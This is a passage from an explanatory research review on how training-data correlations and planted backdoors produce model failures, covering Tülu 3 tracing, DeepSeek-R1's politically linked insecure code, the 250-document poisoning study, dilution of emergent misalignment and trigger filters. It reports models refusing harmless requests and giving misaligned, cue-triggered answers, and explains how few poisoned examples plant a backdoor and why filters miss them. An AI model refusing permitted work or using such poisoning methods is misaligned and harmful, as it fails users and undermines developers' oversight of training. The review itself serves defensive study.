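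The results include cases where leading models of late 2025 responded in ways that would have suited a different prompt. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a son in his room as a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task involving invoices and vouchers because it took the request for attempted financial fraud.

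### What the failure table measures

Murray and colleagues ran the search for five kinds of failure. The table gives the percentage of the search's 75 final outputs that violated the rubric:

| Kind of failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
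| Analysis that ignores other needs, such as distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

The search selects prompts that produce failures over many rounds, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The 100% for Haiku 4.5 means the search ended with 75 harmless requests that Haiku refused. Haiku might still answer nearly all harmless requests from real users.

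Low figures are also hard to interpret, since they may only mean that the search went badly. GPT-5.1 scores zero for needless code, but Murray and colleagues show it answering a list of suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, with a Python program. Comparisons between models are unreliable for the same reason. Tülu 3 has the highest figure for three of the five kinds of failure, but this may be partly because the attributes came from its own training prompts.

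The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every rewording. Except in the search for needless mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

Some cues are nevertheless very specific. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and all 20 of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear rule of syntax or formatting that separated the wordings. Outsiders cannot check whether a dataset caused this behavior, because Anthropic does not publish Haiku's training data.

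### Tracing failures to the training data

For Tülu 3 the data are public, and Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), to search them. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF sorts the descriptions of prompts into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a prompt that the model answered badly, it takes four steps:

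1. **Describe the failure.** A language model describes the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Another one, which knows the rubric, picks out the descriptions that best account for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
2. **Find similar training answers.** TURF retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are closest in meaning to the one picked out.
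3. **Count the features of their prompts.** It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each cluster occurs.
4. **Match the failing prompt.** Among the features of the failing prompt, the one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected cue.

For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language. TURF's suspected cue was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

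A high count is not enough to show a backdoor-like correlation, because a feature that is common throughout the data can get a high count without predicting anything. In the shop refund example, the count corresponds to the share of refusals that involved an order number (38 out of 200), but a backdoor-like correlation depends on the share of messages with an order number that ended in refusal (38 out of 40). TURF therefore identifies candidates, each of which needs further evidence.

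A word count provides some evidence of such a correlation for elaborate language. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those are in a single coding dataset. So the word is correlated with code in the training data, even though it has nothing to do with programming.

The evidence is stronger for LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to type formulas, because Murray and colleagues changed the cue and measured the effect. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, the part of post-training in which the model imitates sample answers. In that dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates those answers it may invent the output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions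 from a different collection without changing the problems. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

Murray and colleagues did a similar experiment with layout. Some of the training examples ask the model to extract information from a passage. These examples typically use labels such as "Context:" and call for answers like "YES" or "No". The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly on the same questions, so the new format had not simply made them harder.

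A cue can also come from a small part of the data. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts are about who made Tülu 3, but the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' language models too. In about 250 examples, the assistant corrects false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the aeroplane. As a result, when someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may reply that he didn't. In several other examples, the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses a range of harmless questions about that phone.

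One of the most frequent correlations is harmless. In more than 100,000 training examples, the prompt contains a mathematics problem in two numbered or labelled parts, and 93% of the answers include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 learned to write the phrase after two-part problems. Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data and confirmed that the training examples cause both this behaviour and the denials of true inventions.

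Some strange answers come from bad training examples rather than misleading correlations. Tülu 3 also answers some simple questions with short stories, and one of its training examples responds to a parent who wants to interest a child in reading with a tale called "Alex's Literary Adventure". A filter that checked whether answers fit their questions could catch such examples individually, but it would not flag a correct answer about James Watt.

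Murray and colleagues found correlations in Tülu 3's training data and showed that the model had learned them. The measured harm was mostly lower accuracy, false statements and needless refusals. Failures like the one with the locked-in child could matter more to a user, but they occurred in models whose training data only the company can inspect.

### More training, larger models and longer prompts

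The later stages of post-training did not reliably remove these habits. Ai2 released a version of Tülu 3 after each stage of training, first on sample answers, then on pairs of answers, and finally with rewards. Murray and colleagues measured several habits in each version, such as answering very briefly in Malay or Indonesian, and leaving out any introduction to a program if the prompt contained "Write a Python function". Some habits became stronger and others weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally persisted. The model still invented sympy results even after it was trained with rewards for correct mathematics.

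Larger models learned these correlations too. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same sample answers. All three had clearly learned the correlations, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

Adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that companies usually place before a user's message, made more of a difference. When Murray and colleagues repeated the search with the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer, though some remained. Tests without a system prompt, like those in the table, therefore probably make the problem look worse than it is for people who use Claude through Anthropic's app.

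Part of this effect may have little to do with what the instructions say. Tülu 3 was less likely to deny a true invention when earlier exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were examples of denial. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to deny when a short question appears alone, as it does in the training data.

### Sentence structure as a cue

A cue can be a grammatical pattern as well as a word or a layout. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models associate such patterns with subject areas. It describes a sentence by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

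To control the correlation, they built a dataset of 21,606 facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. Every fact that linked something to a country, for instance, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". Facts about a work's genre had a different form. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, on these sentences and then asked the models to complete facts. Some prompts used the pattern that belonged to that kind of fact, and others borrowed one from another subject area. The table shows the share of correct answers for the versions trained to follow instructions:

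| Model size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The models had learned to use sentence structure as a cue, and the largest did no better than the smallest on borrowed patterns. When the pattern was the usual one, replacing key words with their opposites hardly reduced accuracy, so Shaib and colleagues conclude that sentence structure can override meaning. But when they kept the pattern and filled it with random words, accuracy fell to 0.24 or less, so the models must also have relied on some of the familiar wording.

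The design also gave the models few other cues, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote vague sentences that do not specify which fact to give. Apart from the subject itself, the sentence was the only sign of whether the answer should be, say, a country or a genre. The experiment shows that models can learn such a cue when it is useful in training, but not that they would rely on it over a clear question.

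In a more realistic test, Shaib and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose ordinary training data included two tasks from FLAN, a collection of instruction data in which many examples share fixed templates. One task is to judge the sentiment of tweets, and the other is to judge sentence pairs of the kind found in SNLI. For each tweet or sentence pair, they recorded which templates led the model to the right answer, and treated those as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. After they replaced words in all the templates with synonyms, accuracy on tweets was 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. The gap was smaller on sentence pairs, at 0.61 against 0.46.

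This procedure makes a gap likely from the start. If a template worked for a given tweet, a near-copy with synonyms will probably work too, whatever the reason. The figures show that OLMo 2 is sensitive to how a task is phrased, but they are weaker evidence that it relies on grammar. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on sentence patterns should do well in familiar domains even when the words no longer make sense. On tweets, OLMo 2 scored only 0.46 with opposites and 0.15 with random words, so reliance on particular words would explain the result at least as well.

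GPT-4o had a similar gap on tweets (0.69 against 0.36), while Llama 4 Maverick had no gap with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues call these results speculative because they don't know whether either model was trained on FLAN. They also report that sentence patterns taken from unrelated training tasks can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Political terms and insecure code

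The cues in Tülu 3 mostly cause errors that a user can see. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a potentially more serious case, in which political terms irrelevant to a programming task make the resulting code less secure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Anyone can download the model's weights, so CrowdStrike could test it without the filters that DeepSeek's app or online service might add.

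CrowdStrike tested each model on 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, running every combination five times for a total of 30,250 answers per model. The plain version only told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client or a political reference, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". A language model then rated how vulnerable each piece of code was, from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also rated.

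With no added terms, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, which was not unusual. Lawfare cites 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

This one comparison is not strong evidence. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 and the answers are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a few of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would show a gap that large by luck. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) or the Uyghurs. A consistent effect across sensitive terms would be much harder to explain by luck, but the company does not give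 the rates or the statistical tests. A check on 85 answers also cannot establish that the rater made errors equally often with and without political terms. The result is plausible and deserves an independent repetition, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Other observations make some political effect more credible. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of those cases, R1 noted in its written reasoning that the group was sensitive and planned the program in detail, but then gave only a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and found much the same biases, often stronger. This suggests that such biases can pass from one model to another through ordinary-looking training text.

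CrowdStrike compared the model's output with and without the terms, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause of the difference. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training to meet them might have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. The association could then have spread to code, as a form of emergent misalignment. A simpler explanation is that the terms partly activate the model's tendency to refuse, which interferes with its work even when it answers. The results are also consistent with deliberate sabotage.

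Two studies from 2026 support the idea that DeepSeek-R1 has distinctive political behaviour, but neither measures the security of code. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions about China. DeepSeek-R1's answers deviated from those of the other models, most of which were Western, but its answers to sensitive questions about American politics did not. The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not deviate on the China questions either. CrowdStrike's result may therefore not apply to every service that offers the model.

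*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese model Qwen3, that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government's positions. It also describes a test of the pattern's effect, which involves strengthening or weakening the pattern and rating the model's answers to 30 political questions. Running CrowdStrike's programming tasks with the pattern weakened would help decide between the explanations. If code for a client in Tibet became as secure as code for other clients, the model's political training would be the likely cause of the difference. If it did not, the cause might lie elsewhere in the data, or the effect might be smaller than CrowdStrike reported.

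## How few examples are enough, and does clean data dilute them?

No filter catches every example that links a cue to a behaviour. Researchers who planted such examples and varied the amount of clean data have found that, for simple behaviours, the number of bad examples matters much more than their share of the corpus, and that a small number is enough. A filter that removes 99% of them may therefore leave enough for a model to learn the link, whereas it would usually be sufficient if the model needed a certain share of the corpus, say one document in a thousand.

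### A handful of images

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) describe a classifier whose training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave every picture with a pink background a higher probability of showing Blair.

To find out how many such pictures it takes, Yang and colleagues planted patterns in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 small images, which show handwritten digits, clothes, and objects such as aeroplanes and cars. Some patterns were small marks, such as a square in one corner, and others were random noise over the whole picture. They added a pattern to a few images of one class, such as zeros, and trained a network on the altered dataset. They then added the same pattern to test images and measured how often it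 raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images raised this measure significantly in all three datasets. Small marks generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on images with the pattern fell, but part of that loss also occurred in networks trained without the pattern, and the loss grew noticeably only at about 10 to 100 altered images. One to three images therefore leave a measurable trace but don't give reliable control of the classifier.

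A second experiment tested natural backgrounds using NICO++, a dataset whose 55,838 training photographs are each labelled with an object and a setting, such as autumn, rock or water. Yang and colleagues removed every training image with a certain setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that object. Networks can therefore learn some natural correlations, but not all, from very few examples. Yang and colleagues caution that their results may not generalise beyond image classification.

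### 250 documents

Three years later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar test on language models. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models of four sizes from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

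Larger models usually train on more text, and these models received about 20 tokens per parameter. The same 250 documents therefore made up a much smaller share of the data for the largest model than for the smallest:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
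| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked in all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and in none with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200. They trained every configuration three times, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double the usual amount of text, with much the same result. In every size, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

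They found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages in more than 80% of cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depends on the training settings. In the datasets of 1,000 examples, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made each weight update 16 times larger.

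Filtering is difficult when a fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the size of the corpus. Suppose 25,000 documents contain a coupling as consistent as this one. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves 250. To leave only 100, which was too few in these experiments, it would have to remove 99.6%, or 99.99% if there were a million such documents. The task also gets harder as corpora grow. If one document in a million contains the coupling, a corpus of 100 million documents has 100 of them and a corpus of 10 billion has 10,000. A filter would have to remove 99% of those 10,000 to leave as many as the smaller corpus has unfiltered.

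But 250 is not a general threshold. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, while the largest version of Tülu 3 has 405 billion. The behaviours were also simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. The effect of some other kinds of poison does depend on their share of the data. Most importantly, the trigger was a rare string that gibberish always followed, whereas an ordinary cue, such as an order number, also occurs in many documents without the unwanted behaviour. The closest natural case in this respect is Tülu 3's habit of denying true inventions, which also came from about 250 examples, but its cue was a type of question rather than a fixed string.

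### Why clean text can leave a cue untouched

A very simple model explains why more clean data need not help. Take the shop from the refund example and let z = 1 if a message contains an order number and z = 0 if not. The model computes a score and turns it into a probability of refusal, p:

score = b + vz, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Here v is the weight of the cue, and b stands for everything that does not depend on it. In a training example, y = 1 if the shop refused and y = 0 if it paid. Training minimises the usual error for yes-or-no predictions, which is −log p after a refusal and −log(1 − p) after a refund. The gradient, meaning the rate at which this error changes with each weight, is

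- (p − y)z for v, and
- p − y for b.

Each training step changes a weight by a small multiple of its gradient, in the direction that reduces the error. When a message has no order number, z = 0 and the gradient for v is exactly zero, so these messages don't change v, however many there are.

Suppose there are enough clean messages without order numbers to hold b at −3, which makes the probability of refusal 4.7%. The weight v starts at zero, and the step multiplier is 0.5. The first example of refusing a message with an order number raises v by 0.5 × (1 − 0.047), or 0.48. After ten such examples, v is about 3.55, and the model refuses 63% of messages with an order number but still only 4.7% of those without one. Adding more clean messages without order numbers keeps the refusal rate for such messages low but doesn't change v.

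A refund to a customer who did give an order number has z = 1, so it does change v. At this point it would lower v by 0.5 × 0.63, or 0.32, which is more than the tenth refusal added (0.21). Only counterexamples that contain the cue can therefore cancel a coupling in this model. The clean data had no such counterexamples for the planted trigger, because no clean document contained it.

Yang and colleagues analysed a related linear model, in which a planted pattern appears in a given fraction of one class. When the pattern stands out clearly from the background noise, its influence jumps as soon as that fraction rises above zero, instead of growing in proportion. They also show that even a simple model can lose a rare cue through weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, including v when the cue is absent. In their experiments, stronger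 weight decay reduced the effect of the planted patterns but never removed it completely.

### Where the simple model fails

In a neural network, a cue activates internal features that many other inputs also activate, so the network does not have a separate weight for each cue. The gradient for a weight attached to such a feature is roughly (p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability, y is the target, and h is the feature's activity. Because h may well be above zero in a clean example without the cue, training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, or occasionally strengthen it.

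Souly and colleagues saw clean data weaken backdoors in several experiments. They planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger slowly became less effective, at a speed that depended on how densely they had packed the poisoned examples, in a way they could not explain. In another run, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, after 142,000 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of additional clean steps, so each drop of the same size took many times more clean text than the last.

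Clean fine-tuning can have stronger effects, which the simple model doesn't predict. When Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all its poisoned examples first, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the trigger's success to nearly zero. Training on more clean data first increased the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor.

The most effective clean examples were German questions with English answers. None of them mentioned the trigger, yet 100 of them reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to almost zero in Pythia. The error term p − y may explain this. After ordinary English text, a model already assigns a high probability to more English, so p is close to y and training barely changes the weights. After a German question, it assigns a high probability to a German answer, so training on an English answer produces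 a large error and large changes to the weights that control the choice of language. The backdoor probably relies on some of these weights. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study which found that language-switching triggers activate many of the network components that normally determine the output language.

The effect of clean data depends on when they arrive and what they contain. Poisoned examples mixed in with clean data keep reinforcing the backdoor until training ends, but nothing reinforces it if the clean data come afterward. Post-training might therefore remove some couplings that a model picks up in pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test this with realistic post-training, and the earlier results they cite are mixed. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Another found that backdoors survived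 more often in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted in pretraining.

### Poisonous fish and insecure code

Emergent misalignment is harder to notice than gibberish because the resulting behaviour is broader than anything in the bad examples. Developers have proposed diluting the bad examples with good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this removes the misalignment or confines it to prompts that contain a cue.

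For their first test, they wrote recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each in a plain version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea.

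With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% for a question about guests at a seafood dinner party. Dubiński and colleagues chose these three questions as illustrations, and with 100 answers per question, each rate is based on only a few misaligned answers. But the general pattern also held for the other mixes and for GPT-4.1, and the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes.

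Dilution hid the problem less well in GPT-4.1 than in the other model. The main text reports zero misalignment on plain questions for all mixes, but the detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of these questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

None of the good recipes in these mixes contained fish, so they gave the models no examples of safe fish recipes. Dubiński and colleagues had generated a safe version of every fish recipe but left those versions out of the mixes. The experiment therefore tests dilution without counterexamples. By the reasoning above, replacing some of the safe pork and potato recipes with safe fish recipes should weaken the cue more, and this would be simple to test.

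In the second test, the good and bad data were unrelated. The bad data were insecure coding answers from Betley and colleagues, and the good data were GPT-4.1's answers to everyday questions from a public chat dataset. Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt as the cue, which told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions themselves had nothing to do with code.

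| Share of insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small amount of chat data was enough to make the models look safe without the cue. With the cue, even a large amount made little difference to GPT-4o. Cutting insecure code from 90% of the mix to 20% reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%. GPT-4.1 improved more, but still gave misaligned answers nearly a third of the time. On some questions, GPT-4o did worse with a smaller share of insecure code. Repeated training runs showed the same reversals, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

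Code templates other than that exact system prompt also raised the rate, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though less strongly. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour in general or only in contexts like those examples. Good data correct the general change but may leave the context-specific one. In the simple model, the chat examples bring b, the general change, back down but don't affect v, the context-specific change. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions therefore measures only b.

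### Good examples after the bad ones

Putting the good data last worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the coding cue. Without the cue the rate was close to zero, but they report it inconsistently, as 0%, 0.1% and a tenth of the rate with the cue.

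They stress that the model would pass a standard test and still be misaligned when the cue is present. That is true, but the remaining problem is small. Three training runs, each with 100 answers to eight questions, gave 2,400 answers, of which about ten (0.41%) were misaligned. These came mainly from two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

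Training on the good examples last produced about 50 times fewer misaligned answers than mixing similar data together. The 6,000 insecure answers and 10,000 chat examples would make a mix with 37.5% insecure code, and for mixes with 20% to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the cue was between 22% and 25%. The comparison is rough because the mixed datasets may have differed in size, but it fits what Souly and colleagues found with planted triggers. It also fits the role of the error term. A model just trained on insecure code answers ordinary questions badly, so the first chat examples produce large errors and large corrections, some of them to features that the coding cue also uses. Once its ordinary answers are good, further chat examples change little, and behavior that depends only on the cue can remain.

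The remaining misalignment also persisted in other models. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4.1 still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers with the cue, though none without it. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some after about 43,000. Chat examples from a different public dataset led to the same pattern. Inoculation prompting, a third remedy in the same study, also left some misalignment that depended on cues.

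Later training is a practical remedy for bad data that enter early. It is harder to use against bad data in the last stage of post-training, because a developer who doesn't know which data are bad can't put them before the clean data.

### Without any good examples

Dilution may hide misalignment so well because the good examples teach the model to misbehave only when the cue is present. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same formatting instruction, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The model adopted the persona only when a prompt contained that instruction. The ordinary examples might have taught it not to use the persona elsewhere.

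Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by leaving the good examples out. He fine-tuned three open models only on harmful advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and each answer did so. He then asked general questions with and without that instruction. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

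| Harmful advice about | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25 | 40.0 |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75 | 21.25 |
| Finance | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25 | 32.5 |
| Extreme sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Extreme sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 8.75 |
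| Extreme sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | 26.25 |

With medical advice, nearly all the misalignment depended on the cue. Adding benign medical examples without the tags hardly changed this, with rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the cue and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. The fine-tuning data therefore doesn't need good examples to confine the behaviour. The finance models also misbehaved without the cue, Qwen in about one answer in six. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too widespread in general knowledge for a model to keep the bad advice separate, but he did not test this. The finance and sports figures are less precise than the medical ones. All are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 answers each, although the stated sample is 400.

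Saxena's three models had already been through post-training when he obtained them, so they had seen plenty of good behaviour without the tags. That earlier training may have helped create the boundary, which he attributes to the contextual cue alone. In the simple model, b and v have the same gradient and rise together if every training example contains the cue. Suppose post-training has left b at −9 and v at 0, so that misaligned answers are extremely rare, and the harmful examples add 4 to each weight. The score is then −1 with the cue and −5 without it, which gives probabilities of 27% and 0.7%. A strong initial tendency towards good behaviour can therefore produce a sharp boundary even if fine-tuning changes b as much as v. Repeating the experiment on models that have had only pretraining would help show how much the boundary depends on post-training.

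Saxena also argues that the models respond to the meaning of the cue rather than its wording. Two rephrased instructions produced misaligned answers in 11.2% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the original. In another run, the training prompts told the model to start with "it looks like a duck", and "it quacks like a duck" worked about as well after training. But the rephrased instructions all contained the same two tags, and the other duck sentences all contained the word "duck", so the models could have been relying on those. A paraphrase with none of the original words would be a better test.

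The study also trained only a small set of added weights, leaving the original ones fixed, and Saxena says that full fine-tuning might give a different result. The medical result is still a warning for filtering, because the bad examples a filter misses may come from the same source and share an incidental feature, such as a layout. The model can then learn to apply what they teach only to prompts with that feature, whether or not the training data also includes good examples.

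## Can a filter recognise the data that cause a harmful association?

A filter can usually find the examples behind a harmful association if they all contain the same unusual word. It does much worse if the cue is an ordinary feature, if the association is spread thinly over thousands of harmless-looking answers, or if the harmful part comes from what the model had already learned. Almost all the evidence comes from datasets that researchers built to have a hidden effect, so they could check exactly what a filter missed. The results are hard to apply to ordinary text, where nobody knows which examples to look for.

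### Planted words and sentences

He and colleagues built a filter that computes the z-score from the refund example for every word and label in a dataset. A planted trigger has a far more extreme score than other words. They therefore treated a word as suspicious if its score was about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and deleted every example in which it occurred with the label it predicted. To catch grammatical triggers, they parsed each sentence into a tree and scored the paths through the tree in the same way.

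They tested the filter on film reviews, texts labelled for offensive language, news stories, and pairs of a question and a possible answer. In each dataset, they poisoned a fifth of the training examples by adding rare words, inserting a whole sentence, or rewriting the text in a fixed grammatical pattern. Then they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the result. Without a filter, every trigger worked at least 95.9% of the time. The table shows the success rates in percent after filtering by both words and grammar, next to the rates for a model trained on clean data:

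| Dataset | Rare words: filtered | Clean | Inserted sentence: filtered | Clean | Grammatical pattern: filtered | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| Offensive language | 32.8 | 32.6 | 37.1 | 38.5 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| News stories | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| Questions and answers | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

The clean rates are above zero because a model that has never seen the trigger still makes mistakes, and some of them match the attacker's label. For rare words and inserted sentences, the filter reduced the rate almost to the clean rate, and accuracy on normal test examples fell by less than 0.2% on average.

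When the trigger was the grammatical pattern in the news stories, the filter removed 92.8% of about 21,600 poisoned stories. That left roughly 1,550, and the trigger still worked almost every time. Filtering by grammar also discarded a lot of good data. The combined filter deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples across the 12 tests. When the triggers were rare words, scoring words alone was enough, and it deleted at most 3.6% of the clean examples.

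Natural correlations are harder to find this way because they are usually less frequent. If all n examples with a cue have the same label, and p is the label's overall rate, the z-score is

z = √(n(1 − p)/p).

When half of all examples have a label, a cue found in n examples can score at most √n. A trigger in a fifth of the 67,349 film reviews would score about 116, whereas a cue in 250 reviews can score at most 16, and a cue in 40 reviews about 6. Cues for rarer behaviours can score higher. At a base rate of 1%, a perfect cue in 250 examples would score 157, but someone would first have to think of that behaviour and label every example for it.

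He et al. also poisoned only 1% of the examples with the grammatical pattern. Scoring words still missed only 0.4% of the poisoned examples in the questions and answers. In the film reviews, it missed 17.1%, or about 115 examples, and the trigger worked 38.2% of the time. They suggest that removing ordinary spurious correlations may explain a slight gain in accuracy on the offensive-language data. But when those data contained no poison, filtering raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. They also warn that their features cover known kinds of trigger, and that other triggers, such as a writing style, may need new features.

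### Hats and tennis balls

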